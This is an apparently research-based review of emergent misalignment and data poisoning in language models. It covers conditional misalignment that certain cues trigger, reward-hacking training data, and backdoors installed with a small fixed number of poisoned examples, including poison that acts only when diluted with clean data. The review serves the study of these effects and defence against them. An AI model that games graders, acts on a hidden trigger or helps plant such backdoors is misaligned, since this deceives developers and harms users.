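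Similarity to the training data doesn't fully explain the harm scores either. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight test questions, which hardly changes their meaning. Harm scores for the same question then varied by more than 50 points out of 100 on average, and distance from the training data barely predicted the variation. Distance also failed to predict how scores varied when they paraphrased the questions. A direction fitted to a misaligned model's own scores predicted the variation moderately well in both cases, but finding that direction requires training a misaligned model first.

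The hardest thing to explain is why the model becomes harmful in general. The delta-rule calculations treat all harmful answers, from insecure code to threats, as a single outcome. But a training step on insecure code raises the probability of the tokens in that code, which contains nothing about enslaving people. For this training to make threats more likely too, the network must already represent the two as related, and the size of the error can't explain why it does. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI* suggests that the association comes from the original training text, because forums where people share insecure code may also discuss other crimes. Other researchers point to persona features, internal features associated with a malicious character.

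Askin and colleagues' experiment with an artificial language gives some support to the idea that earlier training creates the association. They controlled all of the small model's training data, including the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining. For a task that was hard for the model, a larger share made the misalignment spread more widely after fine-tuning.

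## Mixing harmful examples with harmless ones

Harmful answers that a filter misses are usually mixed in with many harmless ones. This makes them a rare category, and the harmless examples give the model some evidence about where the harmful behaviour should stop.

### How large a share is enough

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect answers. One series mixed secure with insecure code, and the other correct with subtly wrong health advice. They asked the models 44 questions that might draw out harmful answers. Insecure code caused mild misalignment once it made up 75% of the data, while wrong health advice caused misalignment at 25%. Mixing doesn't explain all of this gap, because their insecure code caused less misalignment than bad advice even when it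 was the whole dataset. Models trained on insecure code also tend to answer questions with code, which the grader doesn't count as misaligned.

The model's internal activity changed at a much lower share of incorrect data than its misalignment score did. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break this activity into 2.1 million features. The feature they call "toxic persona" is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed them. With only 5% incorrect data, this feature was already substantially more active in both series, although the misalignment score was still 0%.

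The delta rule suggests why the two measures might diverge. Wang and colleagues generated good and bad answers to the same requests, so the requests don't indicate which kind will follow. Under the rule, the predicted strength of harm then settles at the harmful share of the data, which is 0.05 at 5% and 0.75 at 75%. The harmful tendency grows as soon as that share rises above zero, but it begins to exceed the tendency to give the ordinary answer only somewhere in the middle of the range. This doesn't explain why health advice needed a much smaller harmful share than code.

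The feature also helps explain why narrow training makes a model harmful in general, which error size alone couldn't explain. When Wang and colleagues artificially strengthened the feature in the original model, the model's loss fell on every incorrect-advice dataset. Activating the feature is therefore a direct way for gradient descent to reduce the loss. Because the model learned the feature from villains' speech in pretraining, activating it also produces other bad behaviour.

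### A cue that separates the two kinds

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues built a dataset of recipes in which the request does indicate whether the answer will be harmful. Recipes for fish or seafood contain a poisonous ingredient, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the others are safe. This is close to the medical design. The request for a recipe is the shared cue (A), a dish without fish is the common cue (B), and fish is the rare cue (C). The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

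Nobody tested a dish that combined B and C. Instead, the researchers asked eight general questions, each in an ordinary and a sea-themed version. At a 20% share, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% to one choosing guests for a seafood dinner party. The researchers picked out these three questions. Each question had 100 answers, so the last figure represents only one or two of them.

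The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any share of poisonous recipes, but its appendix shows some from GPT-4.1 even at 10%. The model gave more of these answers as the share grew.

In a second experiment, they mixed the original insecure-code data with general chat data, for which GPT-4.1 had written helpful and harmless responses. They asked the eight questions either normally or with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

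| Test prompt | Share of insecure code | GPT-4o misaligned | GPT-4.1 misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | any, up to 90% | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Python string | 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python string | 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only ordinary questions would find almost nothing wrong with a model trained on 90% insecure code. With the Python instruction, some misalignment appeared even when insecure code made up only 5% of the training data. Other coding cues also produced misalignment, although a note that the user was a Python programmer had a weaker effect than a code template.

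Only the set of prompts that produce harm became narrow here. When a prompt contains a coding cue, the model may still endorse extreme views or give dangerous advice on subjects unrelated to code. The effect isn't specific to code or to OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on bad security advice mixed with chat data, looked aligned until the researchers added a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

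The averages in the table rise with the share of insecure code, but results for some individual questions follow a different pattern. Some questions showed almost no misalignment until the share passed a threshold. When the user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, the misalignment rate under the Python instruction was higher at some intermediate shares than at larger ones. This drop is unlikely to be chance, because the researchers trained six models at each of three shares (20%, 50% and 90%) and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. The researchers don't explain the drop. It may occur because models trained mostly on code answer with code more often, which leaves fewer answers that a judge could call misaligned.

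### Why the thresholds differ

In the results so far, the harmful share at which misalignment appears ranges from 5% to above 90%. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports more figures for GPT-4o, from 6,000-example mixes in four domains.

| Study | Harmful data | Harmless data | Test | Share at which misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | 44 questions | 75% |
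| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | 44 questions | 25% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Incorrect code | Correct code | Standard questions | Not by 90% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Incorrect finance, health or legal advice | Correct advice | Standard questions | Above 75% |
| *Conditional misalignment* | Insecure code | General chat | Ordinary questions | Hardly any by 90% |
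| *Conditional misalignment* | Insecure code | General chat | Python instruction | 5% |

The figures from Ouyang and colleagues are only rough evidence. In their results section, they call the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data insignificant, but in their conclusion they describe a dramatic drop in safety at 10%. The table follows their plotted results.

The kind of harmful data explains some of the spread, since harmful code caused less misalignment than harmful advice in both studies that compared them. The kind of harmless data probably matters too. Chat data look much like the test questions, so they give the model almost direct practice at answering them well, whereas secure code corrects the model on coding tasks, which look nothing like those questions. This would explain why a tenth of chat data prevented nearly all visible misalignment, while a quarter of secure code did not. The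 two experiments also used different batch sizes and learning rates, so the difference may not come from the data alone. Grader strictness is unlikely to explain it, because Wang and colleagues found more misalignment despite deliberately using a stricter grader than the original one.

The last two rows of the table describe the same models, so the largest gap comes from the test prompt alone. Sampling can also matter. Ouyang and colleagues generated answers at temperature 0, so the model always chose its most probable next token. A model that would give a harmful answer one time in ten might then never give one. That could be why their threshold for health advice is so much higher than the 25% in the other study.

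*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses two sizes of Qwen2.5 to examine why studies disagree about whether harmless data prevent emergent misalignment. No single property of the harmless data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the standard test, which uses short prompts, and lengthening them substantially changed the measured rates. So no percentage of harmful data can be called safe without specifying the rest of the data and the test.

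### What the harmless examples change

If harmless data make the lesson narrower instead of erasing it, the model should still give harmful answers to requests that resemble the harmful training examples. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 harmful examples from one domain, interleaved with general requests that had harmless answers. The column headings give the amount of harmless data as a percentage of the harmful data.

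| Harmful data | General questions, none added | 1% added | 5% added | 50% added | Own domain, none added | Own domain, 50% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 12.4% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 12.7% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 51.7% | 50.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 13.9% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 16.8% | 16.4% |

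Adding about 54 harmless examples cut misaligned answers to general questions by a third or more, and adding 270 cut them by at least three quarters. Even 2,700 made almost no difference to answers in the trained domain. Each figure comes from one training run, but the pattern is the same in all four domains. Results were similar for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, although the reduction took more harmless data. With medical advice, its general misalignment fell from 35.4% to 26.8% with 1% harmless data added, 11.3% with 5% and 1.3% with 50%.

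Incoherent answers could distort these results, because the judge doesn't count them as misaligned. In the medical case, adding 50% harmless data raised incoherence from 11% to 30%, nearly as much as misalignment fell. But when the original model generated the harmless answers, incoherence rose only to 15% and misalignment still fell to 0.6%, so the improvement evidently isn't just a result of incoherence.

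The delta rule produces the same pattern. The table shows this for the learner from the insecure-code example, which trained first to help (on AB) and then on harmful examples (AC). Each value is the strength of the harmful answer minus the strength of the normal one at the end of training with squared error, so a positive value means the harmful answer is stronger.

| Prompt | After harmful examples only | After a mixture |
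|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question (A and B) | −0.25 | −1 |
| Request like the harmful data (A and C) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary question with a harmful-data cue (A, B and C) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shared cue alone (A) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rare cue alone (C) | 0.75 | 1 |

Without harmless examples, A and C always occur together, so each acquires part of the link to harm. Harmless examples contain A without C, and training on them removes A's link to harm. The training data still include harmful answers to AC requests, so C's link to harm grows until C alone predicts those answers. In principle, then, adding clean data could strengthen the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it.

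The third row corresponds to an ordinary question with the Python instruction. Mixing should make a harmful answer to such a prompt less likely but still possible, and apparently it does. Dubiński and colleagues cite harmful answers at a rate of 65% on code-like prompts for a GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, compared with 22% to 25% for models trained on their mixtures, although the prompts weren't identical.

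The delta rule's predictions fit less well when the mixing ratio changes. With cross-entropy, the rule predicts a 28% chance of harm on such a prompt if harmful examples make up 20% of the data, and 81% if they make up 90%. The actual rates rose only from 22% to 25% for GPT-4o and from 31% to 43% for GPT-4.1. These models trained for one epoch from a strongly helpful starting point, so the rule's final values may be the wrong comparison.

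Error-driven learning suggests that harmless examples should work best when a model drifting toward misalignment would make large errors on them. Kaczér and colleagues selected answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and removed refusals. If a model starts to drift, its errors on these answers grow quickly, and so does the correction. Mixed in at 5%, the selected examples reduced the smaller model's general misalignment after medical training to 1.5%, compared with 4.4% for random examples. For the larger model, the selected examples worked better than random ones in two domains and slightly worse in the other two.

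### Containment without harmless examples

On this account, harmless data cause the narrowing. But *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) reports an equally sharp separation in models trained on no harmless data. Every request in the training set was a medical question that ended with an instruction to put the response between start and end tags, and every response gave harmful advice. The table shows how often three models gave misaligned answers to general questions after this training.

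| Model | Without the tag instruction | With the tag instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

When Saxena added harmless medical examples without the tags, the rates were about the same, at 0.2% to 0.5% without the instruction and 11.8% to 21.8% with it. Saxena's conclusion that mixing plays no role in creating the boundary goes too far, because the rates without the instruction were already so close to zero that adding harmless data could hardly lower them.

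Both learning models predict some containment even without new harmless data, because these were finished chat models that had already learned to answer ordinary requests helpfully. In the delta rule, an extra cue on every harmful example also takes part of the weight that the other cues would have gained. If the tag instruction and the medical topic are separate cues, the margin in favour of a normal answer to an ordinary question doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5. The attention model predicts stronger containment, because the first errors would shift attention to the unfamiliar instruction and protect everything else from change. The near-zero rates of harmful answers look more like the attention model's prediction, but a graded change in strength can also leave the rate at zero, as the results for the persona feature suggest.

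The tags appeared in the training responses as well as in the requests. Harmful advice always followed a start tag, so a model that begins its answer without one is in a context that did not occur in fine-tuning.

Containment was weaker for financial advice. Without the instruction, the three models still gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time, compared with 21% to 40% with it. Each rate probably comes from 80 answers, since the unrounded rates are all multiples of 1.25%. Saxena suggests that the model can't easily isolate ideas such as risk and return because they are part of so much ordinary knowledge. Finance would be the better domain for testing whether harmless data help, because containment there has room to improve.

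The cue doesn't have to be an exact phrase. For Qwen, two rewordings of the tag instruction still produced misalignment rates of 11.2% and 10.0%, about half the 21.8% produced by the original wording. Saxena also trained Qwen to open its harmful answers with "it looks like a duck". Asking it to open with "it quacks like a duck" produced at least as much misalignment as asking for the trained phrase (23.8% compared with 17.5%). Saxena takes this as evidence that the model responds to meaning, although the two phrases also share most of their words.

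### Instructions that become cues

Developers can create such a cue by accident when they try to make harmful data harmless. In the original control experiment with educational requests, the models seemed aligned. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and also found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing class materials, the misalignment rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone wasn't responsible. The rate for GPT-4o reached only 0.3%.

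Inoculation prompting, the defence described earlier, had a similar side effect. The training data contained 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, all 90 with the same formatting instruction. After training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the formatting instruction was present. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts nearly eliminated this behaviour in nine of ten runs, but including that sentence at test time raised the rate to almost 100%.

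The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many runs, even though it means the opposite. Shared wording seems to have mattered more than meaning. With a different inoculation sentence, however, only that sentence and close paraphrases had this effect. A developer can't easily tell in advance which features of an instruction the model will use.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from seven set-ups. Models often learn a trait as conditional on patterns in the training data, so a test without those patterns can make an intervention look more successful than it was.

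Another result supports the idea that larger errors cause more learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions when an instruction asked for them. After training, the instruction led to misaligned answers to general questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the wrong answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. A model assigns higher probability to its own answers, so training on them produces smaller errors. In two other models, conditional misalignment increased with the average loss on the training answers, as error-driven learning would predict. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not reliably reduce its misalignment.

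### Harmless training afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late can train on harmless data after the harmful data instead of mixing them. This works quickly on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on harmless data for 35 steps of four examples each. Secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, which was a single borderline answer, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Some other kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code.

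The speed of recovery may depend partly on superficial features of the data, since Rao and colleagues traced most of one near-instant recovery to differences in response length.

Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 chat examples. After this training, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The clearest failures came from two of the eight questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed some conditional misalignment after about 43,000 chat examples.

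The remaining rate of 0.41% is far below the rate after mixing, which was over 20%. Training on the harmless data last seems to remove much more of the conditional harm than mixing does, although the amounts of data also differed. In highlighting, people likewise favour the outcome they learned last when cues conflict. The delta rule predicts an effect in the same direction. After separate harmful and harmless blocks, its lean on an ordinary question with a harmful-data cue is −0.25, compared with 0 after mixing. Its lean on requests like those in the harmful data is still 0.63 toward harm, which fits the finding that insecure code persisted after training on health advice.

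People's responses to the shared cue A alone would still differ from the delta rule's predictions, but none of these experiments tested that cue by itself. Even if they had, the comparison would be complicated because the models had learned to be helpful long before they were trained on the harmful data.

The coding results may also be too encouraging about order. Dubiński and colleagues describe a more realistic case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models had learned to cheat on their training tasks and become misaligned. Later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks, in which the model takes actions over many steps.

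## Poisoned examples that take effect only when clean data is added

The delta rule implies that harmless examples can strengthen the effect of harmful ones, but in the mixing experiments the harmful examples already had a strong effect by themselves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) found poisoned examples that do almost nothing alone but have a large effect when mixed with clean examples. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

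In these experiments, each poisoned example contains a trigger and the clean examples do not. A trigger is a prompt feature that can later switch on a behaviour the model does not otherwise show. A model that has learned such a behaviour has a backdoor.

### Number lists that teach German

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model learns a trait from another model's output that the output doesn't visibly show. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer everything in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the training data contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions, such as what its favourite colour was. It never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

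Another copy trained on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones. Qwen3-8B had written the clean lists for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar experiment.

Adding clean data also adds training steps. To check whether the extra steps alone could explain the result, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and it still gave no German answers. They did not repeat this check for the smaller mixtures. With 100,000 different poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never exceeded 4%.

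They also fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate was 0% when all the lists were clean and when all were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate also rose and then fell, but it was only 36.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and peaked when 35% were, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

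When the researchers removed the trigger names from all the examples, the rate fell to 0% in each of nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%.

### The same pattern in other data

Three further experiments show that the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning, an unusual process that requires the two models to start from the same weights. The table gives the share of test items with the trigger where the model showed the trait. The last column gives the share for items without the trigger, after training on the mixture.

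| Experiment | Poisoned examples only | Mixed with clean examples | Mixed, no trigger in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists (German answers) | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names (19th-century persona) | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Reward hacking (misaligned answers) | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Handwritten digits (classified as 7) | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

In the bird experiment's poisoned examples, a user named Michael asks for a bird species, and the answer is an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Earlier work found that such names can lead a model to adopt a 19th-century persona. The clean examples have other users, and the answers are names from the same book that are still in use. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B trained on 600 poisoned examples, with and without 20,000 clean ones. Gemma reached 77.3% with the same mixture, but only 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples in a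 training set of the same size, trained for the same number of steps.

The persona rates are probably too high, because the AI judge was lenient. In a hand check of 220 Gemma responses that the judge had counted as showing the persona, the main rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others had archaic fragments, but these also appeared only when the prompt mentioned Michael, so the judge's leniency doesn't explain the difference between users.

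The reward-hacking experiment is closer to real safety training. In the poisoned examples, the assistant games the stated criterion for a small task, for instance by filling a definition with keywords. As in inoculation prompting, a system prompt asks for this by stating that the only goal is to pass the grading script. In the clean examples, the untrained model answers similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt. The untrained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3% of the time under the grading-script prompt, and training on the poisoned examples alone had little effect. In the model trained on both kinds of examples, a system prompt that resembled the grading-script prompt but didn't mention a grading script also raised the rate, to 9.5%.

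Every model trained on 970 examples for the same number of steps, so the more misaligned model trained on 194 poisoned examples instead of 970. The rates come from each run's worst epoch, which inflates them slightly. A model trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% when measured the same way, so the choice of epoch accounts for only a small part of the rise to 15.7%.

The digit experiment uses a small network already trained to read handwritten digits. The poisoned images are digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. The training data also include correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The researchers tested whether adding the patch to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 made the network classify it as a 7. With 500 poisoned images, it usually didn't, but after they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, it did more than half the time. Adding 9,000 more images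 of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

The results for digits 0 to 4 help explain this. After training without clean images of those digits, the network classified 83.5% of them as 7 even when they had no patch. It had linked the wrong label more to the digits than to the patch. Adding the clean images corrected that mistake, so the network linked the label to the patch instead and applied it to other digits that it had never seen with the patch.

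Some poisoned data take effect without clean data. Risky financial advice alone made a model misaligned, and Clarke and colleagues found no homeopathic effect with it. Adding clean data mostly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger, a pattern called conditional misalignment.

### Which clean data have the effect

The clean examples work best when they closely match the poisoned ones. In this respect they are contrast examples, like the harmless requests about filing cabinets.

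With 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean number lists, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German 33.6% of the time. Replacing half of the clean lists with general instructions lowered the rate to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on the source of the answers to the instructions, and replacing all of the clean lists lowered it to 0%. General instructions had no effect in the bird experiment either. The most effective clean examples there used modern names for the same birds as the poisoned examples. With them, Qwen3-8B's persona rate was 60%, compared with about 40% when the clean examples named other birds.

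For reward hacking, the effect depended less on a close match between the clean and poisoned data. The misalignment rate was 6.7% with no clean data, 6.0% with school maths problems, 9.7% with general instructions and 15.7% with matched tasks. A developer who mixes a suspicious dataset into ordinary instruction data could therefore produce some of the effect by accident.

### A regression model of the effect

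Clarke and colleagues explain their results with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of cues to the data while penalising large weights. Their model has one cue for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger. Poisoned examples contain both cues and clean examples contain only the task. If the poisoned examples show the trait at strength 1, the model chooses how much of it to attribute to the task (b_task) and to the trigger (b_trig) by minimising

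n_p(1 − b_task − b_trig)² + q n_c b_task² + a b_task² + c b_trig².

The symbols have these meanings:

- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same prompts without the trigger).
- a is the penalty for attributing the trait to the task. It has the same effect as a extra examples of the task without the trait.
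- c is the corresponding penalty for the trigger.

At the minimum, small changes to b_task and b_trig no longer reduce the total. If r is the part of the trait that neither cue explains, this gives

n_p r = (a + q n_c) b_task = c b_trig.

The three parts b_task, b_trig and r must add up to 1. Writing b_task and r in terms of b_trig, and using L for b_trig, gives the formula in the paper:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

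L is the fraction of the trait that the trained model should show in a chat that contains the trigger but not the task. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task takes up most of the prompt and the trigger is only a name. A strong feature can produce a given response with only a small weight, so the penalty for using it is small.

They illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. The table uses these values for 5,000 poisoned examples with perfectly matched clean ones (q = 1).

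| Clean examples | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger (L) | Not explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Without clean data, the task and the trigger always occur together, and the trait is easier to link to the task than to the trigger. The last term of the formula is then 1,500/50 = 30, which keeps L close to zero. Clean examples show the task without the trait, and 100,000 of them shrink that term to 0.015. The term c/n_p stays at 0.3, so L cannot exceed 1/1.3, or 0.77. With only 500 poisoned examples the limit would be 0.25, which is why the model implies a minimum number of poisoned examples. If the clean data are unrelated to the task (q = 0), L stays at 0.03 however many are added.

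When the total number of examples is fixed and a is negligible, L peaks at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q). For a perfect match, the peak is at 50%. The observed peak of 30% would imply a q of about 0.18. In the bird experiment, Gemma's persona rate was highest when 8% to 15% of the examples were poisoned, which would imply a q of about 0.03 or less. That seems too low for clean examples that use the same requests. The formula gets the shape of the curves right, but nobody has shown that it can predict where they peak.

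The model's hidden states provide some independent support. The researchers measured how far fine-tuning had moved Qwen3-8B's hidden states in the direction that an instruction to answer in German moves them. The instruction itself produces a shift of 736 units. After training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 for prompts that mentioned Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. After training on 5,000 of those lists plus 100,000 clean ones, the shift was 600 for Michael, and there was hardly any shift for other names. The poisoned lists had therefore taught the first model a weak, general tendency that never showed in its answers. The comparison uses only one model for each training set.

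### How it compares with the delta rule

Clarke and colleagues compare their explanation with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. On their account, a strong link between the task and the trait blocks learning about the trigger. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which weakens that link and allows the link between the trigger and the trait to strengthen.

The simplest version of the rule predicts that adding clean data will strengthen the trigger's effect, but not that the poisoned examples alone will have almost no effect. In the earlier notation, the task is A and the trigger is C. B never appears in the poisoned data, so on that data alone the identity w_A = w_B + w_C reduces to w_A = w_C, and each cue would receive half of the trait. Clean examples would then lower w_A to 0 and raise w_C to 1.

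Making the task feature larger than the trigger feature fixes this. With the illustrative values, it is √30 (about 5.5) times as large. A feature's size scales both the update to its weight and that weight's effect on the answer, so the task gains response strength 30 times as fast as the trigger. Ordinary gradient descent would then give the trigger 1/31 of the trait, or about 0.03, even without a penalty.

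The attention model explains the digit experiment less well. The network had learned to read digits before it saw any poisoned images, so the attention model predicts that the network's first errors would shift attention to the patch and protect what it had learned about digits 0 to 4. Instead, the network unlearned those digits and made little use of the patch as a cue for other digits. A patch of nine pixels may be too small to attract attention, but the result looks much more like the network gradually changed how it used all the cues present.

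### The optimizer and other limits

The effect depends on the optimizer, which the regression model does not include. When the researchers trained Gemma on number lists with plain SGD instead of AdamW, it never answered in German at any of three learning rates. With AdamW, the three comparable runs reached 88% to 98%. In the bird experiment, Qwen3-8B picked up some of the persona under SGD, but showed it about as often for Michael (8.8%) as in the control prompts (10.1%).

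Adam partly evens out the steps for large and small gradients, which helps it learn rare classes. In the two-cue example, if every weight moved by the same amount, the task would gain strength only 5.5 times as fast as the trigger, rather than 30 times as fast. A short SGD run might therefore end before the model had learned much about the trigger, which would fit the bird result.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that SGD also fails to transmit a preference for cats, even when its final training loss matches Adam's. But Clarke and colleagues caution that the SGD runs could still have been too short, despite the matching loss.

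Both LoRA and full fine-tuning produced the effect, but it was less stable with full fine-tuning. All nine fully fine-tuned Gemma models learned to answer Michael in German, but six later stopped completely.

Other results contradict the regression model. The formula predicts that poisoned data alone will have little effect in any amount. Yet Gemma answered Michael in German up to 30% of the time after training on 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and 100% of the time after 200,000. The formula also predicts that more poisoned and clean examples will strengthen the effect. But when the poisoned lists came from a misaligned model, training on about 4,700 of them and 95,000 clean lists led to a misalignment rate of 70%, compared with 26% for 150,000 of each.

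The language-model experiments used only two small open models and data that the researchers constructed, and most used a single trigger name. The researchers didn't test names that resemble Michael, so it isn't clear how precisely the models learned the trigger. They also haven't tested pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

The main practical consequence is that a developer could fine-tune a model on a suspicious dataset to test whether it is harmful, find nothing, and then create a backdoor by adding the dataset to a larger collection. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could also form by accident when a model learns from several specialised models and only one of them has an unwanted trait. The subject area of the model with that trait could then act as the trigger.

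### Why a fixed number can be enough

If clean data can strengthen poisoned data, the poisoned share of a dataset is a poor guide to the danger. Earlier experiments usually couldn't test this because they kept the size of the dataset fixed. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) varied the poisoned share from 0% to 2% of 5,000 examples, so a larger share also meant more poisoned examples. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that an attacker needed to mislabel about 5% of the human preference data, or about 2,100 conversations, for a backdoor to survive the whole training process. That result doesn't show whether the share or the number of conversations mattered.

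Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training text. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, and some of the smaller ones received half or twice the usual amount. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, but 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

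They found much the same in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the effect of a given number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German after a trigger in more than 80% of cases once it had seen between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the best-fitting equation for fine-tuning, the required number of poisoned examples grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. If it were exactly proportional to log log n (with natural logarithms), a dataset of 100,000 examples would need only about a quarter more poisoned examples than one of 1,000.

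Under the delta rule, clean examples can't weaken the link between the trigger and the unwanted behaviour, because they don't contain the trigger. The strength of that link depends on how many times the model sees the trigger and how large its errors are on those occasions. Harmless examples can, however, weaken refusals of harmful requests, because harmful and harmless requests share many cues.

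This reasoning also predicts that a lower learning rate will require more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that it did, although the increase was smaller than the delta rule suggests. When they reduced the learning rate by a factor of 16, the number needed rose from 20 to 90, whereas a proportional increase would have raised it to 320.

Another of their results doesn't fit the delta rule, which predicts that training on clean examples without the trigger will leave the trigger's link unchanged. After a model had learned a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, further training on 100,000 such examples removed it almost completely. In a network, the trigger must share weights with other features, so training on those features can erode that link. Targeted correction worked much faster. About 100 examples of the right behaviour in the trained-against situation reduced the German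 backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%.

In the fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues paired each poisoned example with a contrast example, a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The experiment therefore also can't separate the effect of more poisoned examples from the effect of more contrast examples. In the regression model, the contrast examples would help the trigger's link to form, while the harmless instructions, which resemble the poisoned examples less, would matter little.

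### How the required number varies

The number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor differs between studies. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 for a simple triggered reply, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model take a hidden action, and varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when almost half of the data was poisoned.

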